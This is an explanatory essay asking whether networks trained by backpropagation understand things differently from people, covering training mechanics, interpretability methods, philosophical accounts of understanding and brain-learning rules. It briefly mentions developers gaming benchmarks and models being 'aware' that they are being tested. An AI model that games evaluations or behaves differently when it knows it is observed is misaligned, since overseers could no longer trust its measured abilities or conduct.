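# Do networks trained by backpropagation understand things in a fundamentally different way from people?

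## What is a network trained by backpropagation, and what is in dispute?

Almost every modern AI system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights with backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error so that a computer can adjust them all slightly to reduce it. Researchers disagree about what a network acquires through this training. Some think it comes to understand things much as people do. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make the method famous in the 1980s, told a conference that "we understand language in much the same way as these large language models", as Buntz (2024) reported in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*. Others think that networks do understand, but in an alien way. *Mechanistic Indicators of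 Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes internal organisation that could support understanding, but finds that it differs from human thought by running many unlike mechanisms in parallel. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) allows that language models may understand language "in their own ways".

Some say these networks don't understand anything at all. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in 2020 with a story about an octopus, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) retell in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders, learns the statistics of their messages and starts impersonating one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander asks for help with a bear, it has nothing useful to offer because it has never met anything the words refer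 to. On this view, a system that has seen only the form of language cannot learn its meaning, however large it grows. In a 2022 survey of researchers in the field, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The dispute is about how these systems do their work, not whether they can do it. Language models of late 2026 do expert work in mathematics, programming and other fields. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) cites a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but those problems were for school students, and models have gone well beyond them. The dispute persists partly because the models' abilities are so uneven. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes two reactions to these systems, that they couldn't possibly succeed at some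 tasks without understanding and that they couldn't possibly fail at others if they understood anything. Both reactions are guesses about a system's internal workings based on its behaviour. Keyon Vafa, a researcher quoted in Harvard University's *Does AI understand?* (2025), thinks the first comes naturally to people, who assume that something that speaks like a human must have a human-like mental model of the world.

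### Units, weights and layers

A unit holds one number, its activity. To compute it, the unit takes the activity of each unit in the layer before, multiplies it by the weight on the connection between them, adds up the results, adds a constant of its own called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, with *a* for activity, *w* for weights and *b* for the bias:

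aᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + bᵢ)

Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, explain this with an imaginary animal classifier. A unit for paws has an activity of 0.17, and a weight of 18 connects it to the unit for "dog", so paws add 0.17 × 18 = 3.06 to the score for dog. They warn that this example is simplified. In a real network, nobody labels a unit "paws" or tells the network to look for paws. The network finds patterns in its data, and people who examine it afterwards may recognise some of them.

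The trained network is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. Freeborn trained a small network, with about 700 adjustable numbers, on some 260,000 points sampled around a mathematical landscape with a peak and a crater. The network learned a surface made of flat facets joined at the edges, with roughly the right shape everywhere. Freeborn concedes that such networks are literally "sophisticated curve fitters", but doesn't think this supports the sceptics, because a curve can fit the points by capturing the regularity that produced them.

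### One step of backpropagation, by hand

Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the output is. It also needs a way to determine which weights contributed to the error. The smallest network that shows this problem has one input, one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) and one output, with two weights in series and no biases or ReLU.

Suppose the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 0.4, and the right answer, called the target, is 1. The forward pass computes the hidden unit's activity, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, then the output, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and finally the loss, taken here as half the squared error: ½ × (0.2 − 1)² = 0.32.

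The backward pass starts at the output and asks how quickly the loss changes as each quantity changes. That rate is the gradient.

- For the output itself, the rate is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The minus sign means that raising the output would lower the loss.
- The second weight multiplies a hidden activity of 0.5, so its gradient is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4.
- The first weight affects the output only by way of the second, so its gradient is −0.8 × 0.4 × 1 = −0.32. (It matches the loss in size by accident.)

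Gradient descent then moves every weight a little way against its gradient. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight becomes 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66 and the second 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The output is now 0.66 × 0.6 = 0.396, which is still wrong but less so. Two more rounds nearly finish the job:

| Steps taken | First weight | Second weight | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
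| 1 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.396 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.799 | 0.672 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.911 | 0.004 |

The gradient of the first weight used the *value* of the second weight, 0.4. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the general rule that the error at one layer is a weighted sum of the errors at the next layer, multiplied by the slope of the unit's own function. So in a network of any size, correcting an early connection requires the strengths of the later ones, which is one reason people argue about whether a brain could learn this way.

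Working backwards also saves a great deal of computation. One could find the same gradients by changing one weight at a time slightly, rerunning the network and measuring the change in the loss, but a network with a trillion weights would then need a trillion runs for each step. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in one forward and one backward pass, because the calculation for each layer reuses the results from the layer after it.

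*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method widely known, though several people had derived versions of it earlier. The paper stressed the effect on the hidden units, which came to represent important features of the task even though nobody gave them targets.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each with an identifying number. The network turns each number into a list of activities, mixes in information from the earlier tokens layer by layer, and finally assigns a probability to each token that could come next.

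The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text reads "the cat sat on the mat". If the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is 2.3; if it gave 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Backpropagation carries the error back through all the layers, as it did through two weights, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Training repeats these steps over text that often runs to trillions of tokens, according to van Duijn and colleagues, in models with millions to more than a trillion weights.

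Language models start training with no connection between words and their meanings, and nobody builds one in. By the end of training they have a working system for representing what words mean, which they acquired by getting better at prediction. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, admits to having misunderstood this for decades. Like most people in AI at the time, Wright had assumed that a human would need to build the connection into the machine.

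This first stage, pretraining, produces a network that continues text. Developers want one that answers questions and carries out tasks, so they keep training it. They train it to predict examples of good answers, token by token. They also collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, train a second network to imitate those judgements, and use its scores as a reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and the reward is +1 or −1. In one popular method, the network writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. The checker can be any program, because backpropagation only has to run through the network that wrote the answer.

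Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that these later stages of training alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a layer of polite behavior over a neutral core. Lin also points out that the weights stay fixed once the model is in use. A person's brain, by contrast, keeps changing during a conversation. Anything a model picks up from a conversation is held only in the text it is currently processing, unless the product around it saves a note or the developers train it again.

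### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Training specifies which score the network should improve but leaves open how the network improves it. In the two-weight network, any two weights whose product is 1 bring the loss to zero. From the starting point above, the weights settle near 1.02 and 0.98. From −0.5 and −0.4, they settle near −1.02 and −0.98, which gives the same perfect score but reverses the sign of the hidden unit's activity. These two networks give the same output for every possible input, but two large networks can give the same outputs on all the training data and different outputs on the first unfamiliar example.

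A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, which Freeborn recounts, shows that a network can get a perfect score in training either by memorising the examples or by learning something general. They gave networks training examples with random labels, so that there was no rule to discover. The networks still learned every label, which they can only have done by memorising. With real labels, the same kind of network did well on examples it had never seen, so it must have learned something general.

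Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple objective can be met by complicated means. They compare training with evolution, whose objectives amount to staying alive and reproducing, but which produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. They therefore call it a misconception that a system trained only to predict the next token can't be doing anything deeper than stitching likely words together. Their reasoning seems right, and it defeats this popular sceptical argument, but it establishes only that sophisticated processing is possible. We can't tell from the training objective whether a given network does its task by a general method, a pile of shortcuts or some mixture.

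### Looking inside

Researchers can record the activity of every unit in a network exactly, but the recordings are hard to interpret. A brain scanner, by contrast, typically averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons in each small block of tissue, as Keller and Eisenmann note.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact off a network's activity. In one study that Keller and Eisenmann describe, Lennart Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and recorded the activity in its layers. A probe on the twelfth layer then sorted new statements into true and false with 94% accuracy. So the model represents truth, in the sense that a pattern in its activity correlates with whether a statement is true. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the model is working out whether statements are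 true, but a probe can't show this, because the model might not use the information the probe finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists probes as offering "no causal guarantees".

Other methods try to identify the parts of a network that carry out its computations. A feature is a unit, or a direction in the activity of many units, that responds to one recognisable thing and affects the output. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a much longer list. Many of these items are recognisable. A circuit is a set of connected features or units that carries out one identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text.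 If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "Ada" again, one component has already marked "Lovelace" as the token that followed "Ada", and a later component finds that mark and copies "Lovelace".

To test whether part of a network does what it seems to do, researchers change it and observe the effect. Van Duijn and colleagues explain the main technique, activation patching, with a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, which the model completes with "Paris". When the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower in the sentence, "Paris" becomes much less likely. Researchers then run the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrite one component's activity with its activity from the Eiffel Tower run, and measure how much the probability of "Paris" recovers. If that probability was 0.9 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.7 after the overwriting, that component restored (0.7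 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of the difference.

This is much better evidence than a probe gives, but it has its own problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) argues that changing a genuine cause should change behaviour predictably. It also warns that the result of pushing a model's activity in a chosen direction depends heavily on the layer, the strength of the push and the prompt, and that the push can activate other features that merely tend to occur with the intended one. Coverage is also limited. When Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations for the units of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, the explanations closely matched the real activity for a little over 1,000 units and failed for the vast majority.

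## What would count as understanding, and as a different kind of it?

We need to decide what understanding is before we can look inside a network and tell whether it understands anything. Philosophers have several accounts of it, which we can compare using one example. A teacher asks a student why summer is warmer than winter, and the student replies, correctly, that the Earth's axis is tilted. Does the student understand the seasons?

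The science itself is short. The axis leans by about 23.4 degrees and points the same way all year while the Earth goes round the Sun. In June the northern half of the planet leans towards the Sun, so the Sun climbs higher there and stays up longer. In December the southern half does. Many people believe instead that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, which would give both halves of the planet summer at the same time. (The Earth is actually closest in early January.)

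### What philosophers mean by understanding

Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and Stephen Grimm describes it as seeing how the parts of something fit together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* cites both and finds wide agreement among philosophers that understanding is a grasp of connections. A student could know that the Earth's axis is tilted, that Argentina is cold in July and that the Sun doesn't set in northern Norway in June, and still hold these as unrelated facts. Someone who understands the seasons sees that the tilt explains the other two. On this account, a correct explanation is evidence of understanding, but is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. The student may have memorised the sentence about the axis without connecting it to anything, and a person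 can see how things fit together but be unable to put it into words.

Alison Hills defines understanding by what a person can do. To understand why something is so, you must be able to follow someone else's explanation of it, give one in your own words, and reason from cause to effect and back, both in the original case and in similar ones. If the student understands why the Earth has seasons, they should be able to say what season it is in Sydney in December and, on learning that Mars also has a tilted axis, should expect seasons there. Explaining is therefore necessary for understanding but far from sufficient. A student who gives the correct answer about the axis but thinks that Sydney has winter in December shows little understanding.

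Henk de Regt, writing about scientists, asks for a similar skill with theories. Scientists who find a theory intelligible can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. A student who can use the tilt theory, for example, sees at once that the seasons would almost vanish if the Earth's axis stood upright. De Regt does require an explanation. On his view, you understand a phenomenon when you have an explanation of it that rests on a theory you can use, so a student who has borrowed an explanation of the seasons and can't use it doesn't understand them.

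Daniel Wilkenfeld identifies understanding with compression: a person who understands something can get a lot of useful information about it out of a compact representation. The length of the day shows what this means. A table of daylight hours for every whole degree of latitude and every day of the year has 181 × 365 = 66,065 entries. One formula can replace it:

hours of daylight = (2/15) × arccos(−tan L × tan S)

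Here L is the latitude of the place, and S is the latitude where the Sun is directly overhead that day, which varies between 23.4° north and 23.4° south over the year. For a town at 50° north in late June, the formula gives 16.1 hours. When the quantity in brackets falls below −1, the Sun doesn't set at all, so the formula also covers the midnight sun. It can also be used to answer what-if questions that the table doesn't cover, such as how long days would be if the Earth's tilt were different. With a tilt of only 10°, the longest day in that town would last 13.6 hours.

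Compression alone can't be enough, because a zipped file doesn't understand its contents. Wilkenfeld therefore also requires that the person can extract useful information. Here too, giving an explanation is only evidence of understanding. "The axis is tilted" is compact but useless to a student who can't work out what follows from it, while a navigator might use the formula well for years without being able to say why it works. The accounts disagree about the navigator, who has a compact and useful grasp of day length but may not see how it connects with the Earth's motion. Much of the argument about networks is over whether their grasp is like the navigator's or worse.

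None of these philosophers would accept a single correct explanation as proof that a person or a machine understands something. In daily life we often accept one from people, and we are usually right to, because few people learn to explain something without also learning to use it a little. The same inference is much less safe for a language model, which has trained on an enormous number of other people's explanations.

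### Accounts made for networks

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, who wrote *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the grasp of connections and ask what it would look like inside a language model. They describe three tiers, each with its own kind of internal organisation:

- Conceptual understanding requires a feature that ties together the many ways in which one thing can turn up. A feature for winter would respond to "the coldest season", to the French word "hiver" and, if the model takes pictures, to a photograph of a frozen lake.
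- State-of-the-world understanding requires links between features that represent particular facts, such as that July is a winter month in Argentina, and that the model can update when the facts change.
- Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that produces many facts from one rule. A model with such a circuit could work out the season from the date and the latitude, even for a town that it had never met in training.

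Their main example of a concept is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. The researchers checked what else activated it, in case it represented bridges in general or San Francisco landmarks. Similar bridges activated it to some extent, but only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the strongest activity. They then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model would normally reply that it had none, but it now described itself as the bridge, with orange paint and suspension cables. The feature therefore helps produce the model's answers rather than merely correlating with the topic.

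This is good evidence that the model has a concept of the bridge in a minimal sense, but not that it understands bridges. A child may be able to pick out the Golden Gate Bridge in any photograph without knowing what holds it up.

Beckmann and Queloz point to an effect called grokking as evidence of principled understanding. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and seems to stop making progress, but after much more training it abruptly begins to get new examples right. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall when this happens, as expected if a compact rule has replaced a collection of memorised cases. On Wilkenfeld's account, this replacement would be a gain in understanding.

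For Beckmann and Queloz, a model can be in different tiers for different tasks. It may recall a stored phrase for one question, use a rough shortcut for the next and run a general circuit for another, so we have to judge its understanding task by task. The same goes for people, since most adults recall that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 8.

Freeborn defines understanding in a way that isn't tied to language or to human minds. A system understands some property of a target, such as the length of the day on Earth, if it contains an inner model that tracks real regularities in the target, stable "bridge principles" connect that model to the target, and the model supports reliable predictions. The bridge principles make it a model of the target by specifying which state of the world each of its states corresponds to. The predictions must come from the inner model, not from luck or a memorised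 list.

Freeborn uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to decide whether a regularity is real. To pass, the regularity must have a finite description that is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts the data much more reliably than chance. The day-length formula passes this test but the table doesn't. Real systems mostly fall between the two, so on this definition understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn thinks today's networks often have some understanding, though in a fractured form, with competence spread over fragments that each work only locally.

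The obvious objection is that the definition asks for too little. A pocket calculator programmed with the day-length formula seems to satisfy it, at least for day length, and few people would say that the calculator understands the seasons. Freeborn calls the definition deliberately thin, and doesn't present it as an analysis of the everyday word or as sufficient for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding. That's a fair defence, but such a thin definition makes "networks understand" a modest claim. The definition usefully replaces a yes-or-no question with several that researchers can investigate: how compact the inner model is, how widely its predictions hold, and what connects it to the world.

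Freeborn also separates two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether a language model understands human language. The second is whether understanding the language gives it any understanding of the world the language describes.

### Arguments that no such system understands

John Searle published the most famous argument against machine understanding in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers in Chinese. The people outside believe the person understands Chinese, but the person understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding, because a computer also handles symbols by their form alone.

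The usual reply to Searle is that the person in the room does the job of a computer's processor, and that if anything there understands Chinese, it is the whole arrangement of person, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that a person who memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors would be the whole arrangement and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the person would then have two separate sets of abilities. If you asked in English what the Chinese conversation had been about, the person couldn't tell you, because the memorised rules don't pass that information to the rest of the person's mind. That shows that the English speaker doesn't understand Chinese, but it leaves open whether the other set of abilities amounts to understanding.

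The story is also persuasive largely because it makes the task look small. A network that uses a trillion weights for each token has to perform about two trillion multiplications and additions to produce one token. At one operation a second, with no breaks, the person in the room would need about 63,000 years to write the first token. Searle's argument relies on our intuition that nothing in that room could understand Chinese, and we have little reason to trust that intuition when we can't picture what is going on in the room. This doesn't refute Searle, since it's not obvious why a larger number of meaningless steps should add up to a meaning.

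Even if Searle's Chinese room argument works, it can't show that backpropagation gives networks a different kind of understanding, because it doesn't depend on how a system learned. It applies just as well to a program somebody wrote by hand, and Searle applied it even to a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron.

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine with a table that holds a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine could pass any conversational test of that length, yet it has no intelligence of its own, because it only looks up the next line. So the right answers don't guarantee understanding, and it matters how a system produces them. This seems to me correct as a point of logic, and it's the best reason for studying the insides of networks.

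A language model that can handle texts nobody has written before can't be looking them up in such a table, though, because the table would be too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. A very large model has around 10¹² weights, and the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Sceptics can instead appeal to the n-gram model, which is much smaller than a table. It counts how often each word follows the few words before it, so after "The best pet is a" it predicts "dog" if "dog" came next most often in its data. Beckmann and Queloz set out to rebut the sceptical view that language models are n-gram models on a vast scale, perhaps with some cleverer shortcuts added. They accept that models pick up such statistics and memorise some passages word for word, but argue that the same models also contain features and circuits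 that go well beyond this.

Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment raises a different problem. The octopus learns the statistics of messages on an undersea cable and then impersonates an islander. However clever its replies, it would have had no contact with anything the messages are about. One experiment with an early model looks like a real case of this. Keller and Eisenmann describe a standard psychological test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A person who can keep track of other people's beliefs will say that the character expects chocolate. In 2023 Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, often failed to account for how this changed the character's belief, although anybody who has handled a plastic bag would get it right.

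Pi and colleagues later examined such errors and found that many came from a gap in the model's knowledge of the world rather than an inability to represent beliefs. Many of the errors went away when the researchers spelled out what a transparent bag implies. This result partly supports the octopus story, because the model lacked something that people learn by sight. But a few words of text supplied what was missing, and they shouldn't have helped if a system trained only on text can't connect words with anything.

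Many current models also train on images, sound and video, so the argument in its original form no longer applies to them. A more general reply draws on a popular philosophical view that what an inner state represents, in a brain or a network, depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Similarly, an inner state has the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge if a selection process kept that state because it tracked the bridge. Mollo and Millière, whose argument Beckmann and Queloz recount, point out that training is a selection process, because gradient descent strengthens whatever reduces the loss. If a feature reduced the loss by tracking the bridge, then tracking the bridge is its function, and it makes a mistake when it responds to some other bridge. The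 possibility of being mistaken separates a representation from a mere effect such as smoke, which is caused by fire but cannot misrepresent it.

On this view, a network's inner states can gain meaning through training, and the network doesn't need a body. The weak point is that pretraining rewards predicting text, so a feature might have the function of tracking what people write about the bridge, including their mistakes, rather than the bridge itself. When later training rewards answers that a program has checked are correct, it selects for something closer to tracking the facts. I think the argument succeeds against the claim that a network's inner states can't mean anything, but it is less successful at establishing what they mean. It also gives no special role to backpropagation, because evolution and learning in the brain are processes of selection too.

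### Understanding without experience

By the argument of the writer Andy Masley (2026) in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, a model might understand a question without having any experience. Some people resist all of this because they assume that understanding has to feel like something. Masley uses Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it's like to be you. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once, which an outsider could describe completely as a flow of information. Masley argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on either kind, and that where they do, they depend on access consciousness, which current AI models can reproduce. Masley doesn't claim that AI has experiences.

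The example of the seasons supports Masley's distinction. A student who believes that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer may feel strongly that it all makes sense, and be wrong. Another may correctly answer every question about Sydney, Mars and an upright axis without any such feeling, and it would be odd to mark that student down. None of the accounts above requires an experience. Someone could add that requirement, but no test of ability would help show whether it was met.

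Hinton goes further than Masley. In June 2026 he told Kantrowitz, host of the *Big Technology Podcast*, that today's models are already conscious. He argued that researchers describe a model as "aware" of being tested, and that in ordinary speech, to be aware is to be conscious. Critics replied that a model needn't experience anything to recognise a test. They seem to be right, because "aware" in those research papers means that the model has the information and uses it, which is at most access consciousness. Hinton's case that chatbots understand doesn't depend on this argument and is much stronger.

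### Where the disputants stand

Hinton's case for understanding starts from behaviour. In the June interview he said, "You can't answer a question unless you understand the question" (the podcast's own clip, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*). He called it absurd to believe that a system can answer any question correctly without understanding it, as people do who dismiss chatbots as mere predictors of text. In another CEOInterviews excerpt, he mentions how good the models were at explaining why a joke is funny, which takes a lot of understanding.

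This fails as a strict proof, because Block's table would answer every question without understanding any of them. It works better as an argument about what is likely. Nobody can build the table, so a system that answers a huge range of new questions must be using a more efficient method, and understanding is one candidate. It is a stronger candidate the newer the questions are. A system's explanation of a famous joke may come from its training data, but its explanation of a joke made up this morning can't have been stored there. The argument also doesn't show that the understanding works as ours does, which is what Hinton had claimed in 2024.

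In *New interview with Geoff Hinton*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that two systems with similar outputs needn't produce them by similar means. The general principle is Block's, and it's sound. Marcus was writing mainly about consciousness, but the point also applies to understanding. He says a language model "effectively memorizes the entire internet", while a person builds a mental model of the world through experience. But different training doesn't prove different mechanisms, so his claim also has to be tested by examining how the systems work. Researchers who have done this have so far found a mixture of memorised material and more general machinery.

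A related debate about intelligence concerned whether we hold machines to a stricter standard than people. Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that language models already have general intelligence and that, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them, we credit individual people with it "on the basis of much weaker evidence". Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, that good benchmark scores, which developers can often game, don't amount to real-world flexibility. Chen and colleagues are right that we ask for little evidence from people, but the same test can be weaker evidence about a machine, just as an exam tells you less about a candidate who may have seen the questions.

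Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. In an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and suggests adapting those that psychologists use on babies and animals. The interview includes the cautionary tale of Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. It tapped out correct answers with a hoof, even when its owner was away. A psychologist eventually found that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. It had been watching for tiny movements that people unintentionally made when the taps reached the right number.

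Clever Hans is a better warning than Block's table because Hans was a real case. The horse gave the right answers by a method nothing like arithmetic, and a well-chosen change to the test exposed this. Mitchell's two claims are in slight tension, though, because if our methods for measuring machine cognition are as poor as Mitchell thinks, we should also be unsure how alien that cognition is.

Masley accepts that AI may not have a mind like ours but holds that current models really think and understand. They can't do all the thinking that people do, but most people can't think as Einstein did, and we still say that they think. Similarly, we say that a forklift lifts things, although once only people and animals did. Masley also cares about the word for a practical reason, which is that people who deny that AI can "really" think tend to go on to predict that it will never discover anything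 new or reason through an unfamiliar case. Those predictions can turn out false however we define thinking.

### Four things that "a different kind" could mean

People who debate whether networks understand in a different way from people are often answering different questions. The difference could be in how networks learn, how they are organised inside, what they get right and wrong, or whether they have any meaning or experience at all, and different evidence bears on each.

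| What might differ | What the claim means | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Way of learning | Brains change their connections by some other procedure than backpropagation | Recordings of how connections in the brain change during learning; comparisons of networks trained by different procedures |
| Inner organisation | The representations and procedures that do the work are unlike ours | Comparisons of brain activity with network activity; circuits, tested by changing them |
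| Pattern of success and failure | Different tasks are easy and hard, and the mistakes are different | The same unfamiliar problems given to people and models, with a comparison of their errors as well as their scores |
| Nature | One has meaning or experience and the other has none | Mostly philosophical argument about what meaning and experience require; tests of ability bear on it only indirectly |

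One of these differences can occur without the others. Two students can learn about the seasons in different ways, one from a lecture and the other by carrying a ball around a lamp, and end up with the same understanding of them. Two systems can also be organised differently and give the same answers, as the table and the formula do when the questions are only about the actual Earth.

Keller and Eisenmann use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr to help distinguish these. Marr separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. Claims about inner organisation are about the procedure. Chips and neurons are different materials, but different materials can carry out the same procedure.

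The pattern of success and failure is the easiest of the four to observe. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, predict that AI will have "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, in combinations not found in people. They object to placing AI at a single point on a line from stupid to brilliant. But a strange pattern doesn't by itself show a strange mechanism. For example, much of GPT-3.5's trouble with the transparent bag, which looked like a failure to understand belief, turned out to be a lack of knowledge about bags.

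Backpropagation would be responsible for a difference in understanding only if the brain learned by some other procedure and that difference in learning produced a difference in organisation. Networks trained on the same data by other procedures should then not show the same difference from the brain. If they did, the cause would more likely be the data, the network's design or the task.

A reasonable test of whether two things differ in kind, and not just in degree, is whether more of the same would remove the difference. If a model makes fewer mistakes about transparent bags as it gets more data, the gap between it and us was one of degree. The table and the formula differ in kind, because adding rows for the actual Earth, even for every village and every minute, would never make the table cover an Earth with a tilt of 10°.

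Whole systems rarely work only like the table or only like the formula. A network or a person may work like the table on some questions and like the formula on others. The two mechanisms differ in kind, but if a network and a person each use both, they may differ only in how often they rely on each mechanism.

People also understand things differently from one another. One astronomer pictures a tilted globe while another thinks in equations. Someone blind from birth learns what "transparent" means largely from what other people say, but we don't normally conclude that they have a fundamentally different kind of understanding. A difference between networks and people should count as fundamental only if it is larger than the differences we already accept between people.

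## Does the brain learn by backpropagation, and does the learning rule matter?

The brain almost certainly doesn't run the textbook version of backpropagation, but it may do something with much the same effect. Hinton, who has worked on this question for most of his career, said in a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) that we don't know how a brain gets information about whether to strengthen or weaken a connection.

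### Three objections

In the earlier example with two weights in series, 0.5 and then 0.4, backpropagation needed the value of the second weight to correct the first. A computer can look that value up. A typical connection between neurons carries signals in only one direction, so in a brain the error would have to return along a different connection. That connection would also need a strength of 0.4, and would need to change whenever the forward one did. Researchers call this the weight transport problem, and they haven't found such exact mirroring in the cortex.

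Timing is another difficulty. Backpropagation runs the network forwards, then holds its activity fixed while it sends the errors back. The cortex never pauses like this, and its neurons send signals up and down the chain of brain areas at the same time. As *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* points out, activity from higher areas could then interfere with the response to what the eyes see, and sensory signals could get mixed up with error signals.

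The third objection is that backpropagation gives every connection its own correction, whereas the brain's best-known teaching signals, such as dopamine, reach large groups of neurons at once. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT's news service that learning from such signals works but is inefficient, because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". A single signal can show that a network did badly, but not which connection caused the error. Testing one connection at a time would identify it, but Hinton told Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that learning to recognise birds this way would take billions of years.

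### Ways round the objections

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn without mirrored connections. In their method, feedback alignment, errors travel back through connections whose strengths are random and never change. The two-weight network shows why this can work. If the feedback connection has a strength of −0.7, where backpropagation would use 0.4, the first weight initially moves in the wrong direction, and the output falls from 0.2 to −0.32 over four steps. But the first weight soon turns negative, which makes the ordinary corrections push the second weight below zero too. The second weight then has the same sign as the feedback connection, so the first weight's corrections point the right way. After ten steps the output is within 1% of the target. The method is named for this alignment of the forward weights with the random feedback.

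Predictive coding deals with errors locally. In one common version, each layer predicts the activity of the next, separate units measure the mismatches, and the network's activity shifts to reduce those mismatches before any weight changes. To train the two-weight network this way, we fix its input at 1 and its output at the target, 1. The input predicts a hidden activity of 0.5, but a higher activity would predict the output better, so the hidden activity settles at about 0.78, where the sum of the squared mismatches is smallest. Each weight then changes according to the activity at one end and the mismatch at the other. With the same step size as before, 0.5, the weights become 0.64 and 0.67, and the output rises to 0.43, compared with 0.40 after one step of backpropagation.

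The corrections are similar because the methods are closely related. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a predictive coding network has settled, errors spread through it in the same pattern as in backpropagation. The activities differ, though, so the changes to the weights aren't identical. Predictive coding still needs mirrored connections, since the hidden unit had to use the second weight in reverse to settle at 0.78.

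Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that earlier researchers were wrong to treat this shift in activity as a nuisance. In what they call "prospective configuration", the network first finds the activity it should have had, then changes its weights to make that activity more likely next time. Their networks also partly solve the mirroring problem, because the forward and backward connections between two neurons always change by the same amount, so connections that start equal stay equal. If connections also decay over time, even unequal ones can become equal.

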